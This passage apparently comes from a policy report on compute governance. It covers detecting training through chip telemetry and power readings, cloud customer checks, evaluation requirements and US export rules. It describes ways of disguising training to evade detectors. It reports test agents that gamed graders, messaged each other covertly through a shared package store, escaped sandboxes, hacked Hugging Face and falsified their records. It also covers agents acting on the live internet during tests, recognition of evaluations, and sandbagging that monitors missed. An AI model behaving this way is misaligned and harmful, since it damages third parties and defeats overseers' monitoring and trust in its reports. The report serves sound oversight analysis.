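The provider knows from its bills how many chips the customer used and for how long, but it may have to guess the utilisation and the number format. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The table shows how the estimate changes for the same 10,000 chips, assuming each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit format.

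| Number format | Utilisation | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 39 days | 386 days |
| 16-bit | 40% | 29 days | 289 days |
| 16-bit | 50% | 23 days | 231 days |
| 8-bit | 40% | 14 days | 145 days |
| 8-bit | 50% | 12 days | 116 days |

If a provider guesses wrong about a customer's workload, the warnings in Egan and Heim's scheme could be useless. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the provider assumes 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation. The provider would send its 50 per cent warning after 145 days. If the customer was really using 8-bit numbers, the customer would cross the threshold that same day.

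The provider could also overestimate the size of a training run. Developers try out ideas and repeat parts of the work, so a project may use two to four times as much compute as the final run, according to Egan and Heim. A customer that has used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total may have used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP on any single training run.

Even careful estimates of computing needs can be wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time and reach 10²⁶ after 57 days.

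A cautious provider could first estimate the most compute a customer could have used, assuming the fastest number format and 100 per cent utilisation. If that estimate is below the threshold, the provider does not need to investigate further. For other customers, it could measure the chips' actual utilisation. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because they think most customers will be either far below the threshold or clearly above it.

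### Telling training from inference

The amount of compute a customer uses does not show what the customer is doing with it. A company might use 10,000 chips to train a new model or to answer millions of users' questions with an existing one, and a rule about training would apply only in the first case. A provider could ask the customer which it was doing and check the answer against readings from the machines.

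This is possible because training involves more steps than inference. In training, the model processes some data (the forward pass), and the chips calculate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors (the backward pass) and update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount.

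In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited programs that identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model a machine was running. They warned that real customers' work would vary more than the work in these tests. They also thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if providers had to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of GPU, and taught a program to tell training from everything else. The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of non-training work as training.

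False alarms could still outnumber real cases if training is rare. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training and that the program makes errors at the same rates as in the experiment. The program would correctly flag about 10 jobs and wrongly flag about 30. The provider would therefore have to investigate before reporting anyone, and would do better to check only customers with very large clusters.

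Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training in new ways to evade the program, such as mixing it with inference or making it look like cryptocurrency mining, and then retraining the program on the disguises. It learned to recognise every disguise it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they retrained it without each of 20 families of disguise in turn, and its accuracy on the omitted families averaged 92.2 per cent. Its accuracy was lowest, at 43 to 87 per cent, on disguises by an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the program.

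The program did better when the disguised training ran on several chips at once, detecting it at least 99.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, because frontier developers always use many chips. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

Readings from the chips are fairly trustworthy if the provider takes them and the customer cannot change them. They are much less trustworthy if a regulator suspects the provider itself, which could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. An inspector could avoid this problem by measuring electricity use from outside.

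In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether measurements from a chip's power cables can reveal what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, with ten million measurements a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Weight updates during training were especially easy to recognise.

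The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. The program detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even without earlier examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth, which mixed inference with brief updates to a small fraction of the weights, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. That rose to at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power during an update. It is unclear how well the method would work on other types of chip, and inspectors would need physical access to the machines.

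Installing one meter for a whole building would be easier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to recognise training from such a meter. In a large training run, the chips typically calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. The meter needs only two readings a second. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

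Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated this method over short periods. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a whole day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same increase applied to a 29-day training run, the run would take 56 to 106 days on the same chips.

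These results are less certain than the others because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their method also detects the rhythm rather than the training, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. A provider or regulator could use it to decide where to look more closely, but an alarm would not prove that anyone had broken a rule.

### Confidentiality, cost and the comparison with banks

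None of these methods requires anyone to read a customer's code or data, which makes them easier for developers to accept, but they could still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the structure and weights of AI models, and even the text that users typed. Inspectors with a fast probe could learn much more than whether a chip is training a model, so rules would have to limit what the inspectors record and who can use it. A slow meter for the whole building would probably reveal less.

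Foreign customers may also worry about the provider's government. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Customers who fear such access could move to providers with less supervision. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records to themselves and report only when they have good reason to suspect a violation. Providers could report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments instead of the American one.

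KYC rules have been expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The cost for compute providers should be much lower, because a scheme with a high threshold would cover only a few customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars. If a thorough check cost $100,000, for example, it would add 0.2 per cent to the price of a $50 million order, but it would cost ten times the price of a $10,000 order.

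Cloud providers should also be easier to supervise than banks in some ways. The United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that matter for AI, as Interconnected points out, and most of the large cloud companies already meet strict rules because they have banks as customers. However, a bank can see a payment's amount, sender and recipient, which are often enough to raise suspicion, while a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses but not what that compute produces.

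The history of banking also suggests that providers might ignore the rules at first. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers then tried harder to avoid detection, for example by splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer might similarly divide its work among several cloud providers.

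Large providers can afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones. Interconnected warns that KYC rules would strengthen the biggest cloud companies, and calls it unsurprising that Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea. Heim and colleagues share the concern about competition. A high threshold would help small customers, but a small provider with one very large customer would still need to set up the whole system of checks.

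### Providers with a stake in the outcome

A provider that owns a developer, or has invested in it, profits when the developer progresses quickly. Heim and colleagues warn that the two companies may have a strong incentive to agree on false reports. The problem is worst when a developer has its own data centres, as Meta does, because it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest more outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, operating licences and limits on partnerships that encourage collusion.

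Providers without shares in a developer can also have a conflict of interest. Oracle has long leases to pay for and needs customers as large as OpenAI, so it would have a financial reason to overlook a violation. A provider that competes with its customer has the opposite incentive. SpaceXAI, for example, could report Anthropic over minor problems, or use records of Anthropic's work at Colossus 1 to learn about its plans. Rules could forbid providers from using such records for their own business and let developers appeal before they lose access.

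A regulator that cannot trust the provider needs measurements that the provider cannot falsify. The building-wide meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would be outside the operator's control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that could be built into chips to count clock cycles or other signs of activity, from which a regulator could estimate the compute used. Rahman and Tajdari think that, against a dishonest owner, their own method would also need tamper-resistant readings, a secure way to send them and monitoring software that the owner cannot replace.

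### When the customer is an AI agent

KYC checks establish which person or company is responsible for an account, but not who or what is using it. This matters if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) start to rent compute. Egan and Heim briefly consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. They think providers should make sure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity.

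An AI agent could get past a provider's identity check in several ways. If it used its employer's account, the provider would correctly identify the employer, but people there might not know about the order. The provider could reduce this risk by asking a named employee to confirm large purchases. If the agent used a login stolen from another company, the provider would have checked the wrong customer and would have to notice unusual activity on the account.

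An agent might also open a new account with forged documents. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were already advertising AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents. Checking the details against a government register would catch some forgeries, but it would not catch an agent that had paid a real person to open the account. In that case, the provider would at least have a real name to give investigators.

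A scheme designed for frontier training might never check an agent that runs a copy of itself, because the copy needs only enough chips for inference, which takes far less compute than training a frontier model. Light identity checks for all customers would apply to the agent, but thorough checks for customers above a compute threshold would not. To subject the agent to thorough checks, the government would have to lower the threshold so far that providers also had to investigate thousands of ordinary businesses.

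## Evaluation as a condition of using infrastructure

A cloud provider can learn who rents its chips and roughly how much computing they do, but somebody has to test a customer's model to find out whether it could break into a hospital's network. A government can make testing compulsory by forbidding data centres to run a model until a tester has examined it.

### What the rule has to settle

Developers need to know which models the rule covers. A compute threshold is simple, but it misses small models with dangerous abilities. The United States has instead chosen a trigger based on ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 directs national-security agencies to build a classified test of cyber skills, and a model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". This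 trigger is tied more closely to the danger, but nobody can know that a model is covered before testing it, and a developer without access to the threshold cannot check for itself.

The tester could be a government body, a private company or the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that government testers can bring in national-security expertise that others lack. Irregular, a private company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them. The Federation of American Scientists prefers research centres funded by the US government, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work.

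The tester needs the model without safeguards to measure what it is able to do, and with them to find out what an ordinary customer could get from it. Developers frequently give CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, models with reduced or removed safeguards. The tested weights must also be the ones that customers later use. A provider could check this with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight files, which changes if even one weight does, but the developer would have to let the provider read the files.

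How much a tester learns depends on what the developer lets them access. A tester who can only send requests and read the answers will miss things visible in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Testers may also want to retrain the model on dangerous material or question the engineers. Each kind of access exposes more of the developer's secrets, so developers are likely to offer as little as the rule allows.

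Defining what counts as passing is harder. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. These policies use capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. But a model that crosses a threshold does not necessarily fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that the company strengthened the protections and released it anyway. A pass mark for such a model therefore has to cover its safeguards too.

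OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in a set of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 59 per cent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers high-risk. Still, a regulator that accepted a 91.5 per cent refusal rate would be relying on somebody to notice the failed attempts.

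Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch mistakes. If a model fails, the decision-maker could require better safeguards and a second test, limit it to vetted customers, or refuse it. If the model has already done harm, the developer also has to find out why. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the proposed repairs would work. The Decoder reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

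### Telling the government, being tested and needing permission

A duty to notify is the lightest requirement. The developer tells the government that it is training or deploying a model, supplies some facts and carries on. The US executive order of 2023 worked this way for large training runs. Under a duty to be tested, the developer must hand over the model and wait for the results, but it may deploy the model regardless of the results. A licensing requirement lets the government refuse permission.

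Suppose a model can take over a simulated company network in seven out of ten attempts. If the developer only has to notify the government, the government may never learn this unless the notification form asks for test results. If the model must be tested, the government learns the result and can warn banks and hospitals, but the developer can still release the model the next day. A licensing authority could block the release until the safeguards improved. It would need published criteria and some form of appeal, because a refusal could cost the developer billions.

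A government with little leverage may only be able to demand a notification. If every week of delay costs a developer $2 million, a notification costs it almost nothing and a 30-day test costs about $8.6 million. The cost of a licence has no clear upper limit, since the developer may have to repair and resubmit the model several times. To enforce a licence, a provider could ask for the certificate before it switched on the machines. To enforce a notification requirement, it would only have to check that the developer had filed one.

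### Four moments for the check

| Moment | What a tester can examine | Who could enforce the check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Plans, security, earlier models | Operator of the training site | The model does not exist yet |
| Before internal deployment | A new and perhaps unfinished model | Operator of the training site | Outsiders cannot easily see when internal use begins |
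| Before public release | The finished model and its safeguards | The developer and every platform that offers the model | The developer may have used it for months |
| Before hosting in a given country | The finished model and its safeguards | Local data centres and platforms | The developer can serve the model from elsewhere |

A check before training can stop a model from being built, and the site's operator can enforce it by refusing to supply the chips. But at that stage the tester can only examine the developer's plans, security and earlier models. Refusing permission on that evidence would be hard to justify unless the security was plainly bad.

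A model can be tested before its developer deploys it internally. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by staff, theft and harmful autonomous action as dangers that can arise before the public has access. OpenAI introduced such a check with Astra, requiring an evaluation of the model's behaviour before internal use. A government would struggle to impose the same check from outside, because developers save and try out unfinished versions throughout training. An operator that sees the chips running inference cannot tell whether the model is in a harmless trial or has started writing the company's software.

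Most government testing now takes place shortly before public release, when the date is clear, the safeguards are ready, and the developer wants something that could be withheld. But by then the weights may already be in several data centres. A government with no frontier training sites in its territory can require testing only at the last stage, before a model is hosted in the country. Australia has proposed its own early-access condition. Refusing to allow hosting at that stage protects people only from the copies that would have run locally.

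### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit known software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

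Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat and found Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the sandboxes shared. They could write to each other there by creating folders with messages in their names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents wanted to fool the program that graded their work, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

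The agents first reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory. Two days later, one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. METR estimates that 700 agents took part.

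OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, they found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals that the company missed or did not act on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and by 25 July had stopped all work with the research model.

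A test before public release would not have covered that model, since OpenAI planned no release. A check before internal deployment would have covered it only if the rule counted testing as deployment. Even then, someone would have had to run the model to check it, and the harm occurred during such a run. A condition on the laboratory would have been more useful than another test of the model. The government could require proper isolation, constant monitoring and a person with the duty to stop a run. OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have flagged the attack, so testers could perhaps remove a model's refusals without switching off the systems that monitor it. The company that hosted the machines would have struggled to detect the attack from its chip readings, because they would show ordinary inference whether agents were attacking a website or solving a permitted exercise.

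Government testers have had similar trouble. Between 25 and 28 July, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned actions on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to plant an attack in someone else's project. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations disclosed incidents on the same day. A law that sent every frontier model to outside testers would mean such models ran without safeguards in more places, so the testers would need security rules too.

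METR's investigation also shows what access can mean in practice. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its wording, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this. The volume of material would still be a problem, since METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

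### How the British and American institutes test

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to hand over a model. CAISI works through agreements, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements. CAISI had no permanent basis in law at the time, and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

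The June executive order added a second voluntary route. It asks participating developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether failing has any consequence.

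AISI depends on goodwill even more, because the leading developers are American. In September the White House asked them to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money will pay for better tests, but it does not oblige anyone to submit a model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements.

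UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two institutes' joint testing in July of a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws into a working attack. The flaws are in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

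| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | not stated as one figure |
| Flaws that gave full control (running any code) | 0 of 41 | not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 | not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

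Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. Its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A host country could face the same restriction if it had to test a foreign model on the developer's terms.

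Good tests also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models completed it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). The faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours. A law that named a particular test as the standard might need amending every few months.

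### Why a clean result can be wrong

A test can miss a dangerous capability by chance. Kimi K3 took over the simulated network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, it would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Testers would need 29 attempts to bring that figure below 5 per cent, and criminals can try thousands of times.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, which researchers call incomplete elicitation. A model often does better with more tokens, better tools or clearer instructions. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The model also failed a test on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office network that came before them, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial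 machinery. Someone who rents more computing power than the testers used may get more dangerous capabilities from the same weights.

The simulated networks can also exaggerate the danger. They have no defenders, no alarms that careless moves would set off, and a route to the end that the designers know works. A model that completes one might fail against a well-run bank. A result that suggests a model is dangerous could therefore also be wrong, and a developer who lost hosting access because of it would have a fair complaint.

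More troublingly, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox and found that, despite precautions, it could name the institute, identify one of the operators and reconstruct some of the institute's research. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in trials, and the monitors that read its chain of thought did not catch it. The trials show that the monitors might miss sandbagging, but not that Astra would do it without instruction. Overall, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

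OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, also concedes in a September update that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Test records can also be misleading. OpenAI's agents, to Hugging Face's detriment, learned to make it look as if they had run a different command, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the records it checked.

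A clean evaluation result justifies only a limited decision, such as permission to host one version for one kind of use until a set date. Testers can make the result more reliable with more attempts, larger token limits and access to the model's internals. All of these take time, which developers consider a drawback.

### Four hard cases

**A foreign model on local machines.** Suppose a local cloud company wants to offer Kimi K3. Moonshot has no duty to help the government and may have no staff in the country, so in practice the cloud company would be the applicant. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has released the weights since the July test, so the government could now run the model on its own machines and test it however it liked. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after its release. If the model failed, the cloud company could add filters or withdraw it. A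 closed foreign model would be harder to evaluate, because its developer would have to trust the government or the local host with the weights. Many developers would probably refuse and serve the country from abroad.

Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new material. A business might do this to teach the model its product range, but a criminal could also use it to remove the model's refusals. Developers can make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its original training, but AISI found in October 2026 that this protection does not necessarily survive fine-tuning in models that work with proteins. Testing the original version is therefore not enough. The government could require testers to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes themselves and evaluate the most dangerous version they can make.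 That would cover many later changes, although a skilled attacker might still produce something more dangerous than the testers did. It would not help a provider that rents out bare machines and cannot see which weights its customers load.

Delay is a more realistic aim here. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A hosting condition that keeps a closed model from criminals may give defenders time only until an open-weight model catches up.

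If a developer updates a model every week and a test takes 30 days, there will be four newer versions before the results are ready. The government could require a full test for major changes and a short automatic one for the rest. It should judge the size of a change by comparing the new version with the last one that had a full test. Suppose a rule instead required a full test only when a model's success rate at cyberattacks rose by more than five percentage points over the previous version. A model that gained one point a week would never trigger a full test, and after half a year it would be 26 points better. New tools, larger token limits and weaker filters would also have to count as changes, because they can make a model more dangerous while its weights stay the same.

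When an agent uses a small rented server, the server may not contain a model. It can run a short program that sends requests to a model in a large data centre and carries out the answers. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks. The model stayed on machines that OpenAI controlled, so Modal would have had no model to test under an evaluation requirement. The company that runs the model is in a much better position to evaluate it beforehand and cut it off afterwards.

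If the agent carries its own open-weight model, no such company exists, and the requirement would fall on the owner of the server. The owner could enforce it only by reading customers' files, which few governments would want for ordinary web hosting. The owner can still close the account in response to complaints, but only after the agent has done something objectionable.

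## United States law on cloud customers and remote use of chips

American export law mainly covers things that cross borders. A rented chip stays where it is, so for years the US government treated the rental as outside the export rules. The Commerce Department changed much of that position in November 2026, while Congress was still debating a bill to give the department the power to do so.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

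A seller needs an American export licence to supply an H100 to a Chinese company in Shenzhen, because the chip has to enter China. If the company instead rents an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stays there while the company sends in its code and data and downloads the finished model over the internet.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, advised that its rules did not cover cloud computing services. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

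The advice became much more important after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would be about two-thirds of the computing power at Abilene and would increase China's total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent.

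### Commerce's existing powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce authority over exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce can also restrict what Americans anywhere do to help foreign military-intelligence services or weapons programmes. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from controlled American goods. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a specified export.

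Anthropic received such a letter in 2026. According to IAPS, the letter required a licence to send its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and was based on the controls for military intelligence. IAPS says it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as sending it. Anthropic shut off access anyway, presumably because it read the letter as covering such use. Commerce was therefore able to interrupt a frontier developer's service without publishing a rule or controlling a data centre.

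Companies would find such decisions hard to challenge. The 2018 act exempts these decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review government agencies, so a company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Early attempts to identify customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, a day before his first term ended, in response to foreign hackers renting American servers. The order directed the Commerce Department to make US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify their foreign customers' identities, and allowed the department to restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or countries. Providers had no new duties until the department wrote the rules.

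The Commerce Department proposed customer-identification rules for cloud providers in January 2024, after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a concern about AI. Providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks. In practice, they would have had to check American customers too, at least enough to confirm that they were American. As far as is known, Commerce never finished the rule, so neither it nor the 2021 order has bound any provider.

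Executive Order 14110 bound a few developers for about a year. The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel the developers of the most powerful systems to report to it. The order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report their location and size. Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the proposal became final.

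California came close to regulating domestic customers too. Its SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, contained a clause for operators of clusters of that same size. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill (above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million), the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was and what the compute was for;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
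- keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down everything that the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill required developers to test their models, but the cluster clause did not require operators to ask for the results, so an operator could have provided computing power to a developer that had done no testing. The clause also did not say when an operator should use the shutdown switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. California's later frontier-AI law, SB 53 of 2025, has no similar clause for cluster operators.

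### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance that replaced it

The Biden administration's last and much broader attempt was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with generous exceptions for 18 countries, and limited how many chips most other countries could import. It would also have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights.

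The 2025 rule made it easier for data-centre operators to get chips if they accepted conditions on security and on who could use the chips. It built on BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let approved data centres in certain countries receive chips without a new licence for each order. The 2025 rule also required approved companies to limit how much of their AI computing power they placed in particular regions.

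Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration announced shortly before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's main licensing requirements therefore never bound anyone in practice, and BIS formally removed them in November 2026. BIS kept one important part, which gives it worldwide authority over certain foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology.

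In May 2025 BIS also issued guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies. Suppliers were already subject to bans on supporting certain military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction uses, and they were now to treat such training work as a warning sign of a possible violation. A foreign company risked being put on the Entity List if it trained a model that could support those uses. A supplier could still argue that its work was commercial, for example if a data centre in Malaysia was training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer.

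Commerce tightened its position about a year later, saying it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to companies headquartered in China even if their offices were elsewhere (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*). Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS published a binding rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS 2026), which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

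The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the limit equals about 750 H100s.

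This is a low limit for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips at each of ten data centres, but if it connected them to train one model, BIS could treat them as "linked data centers" and add up their capacity. Separate sites would be more useful for inference.

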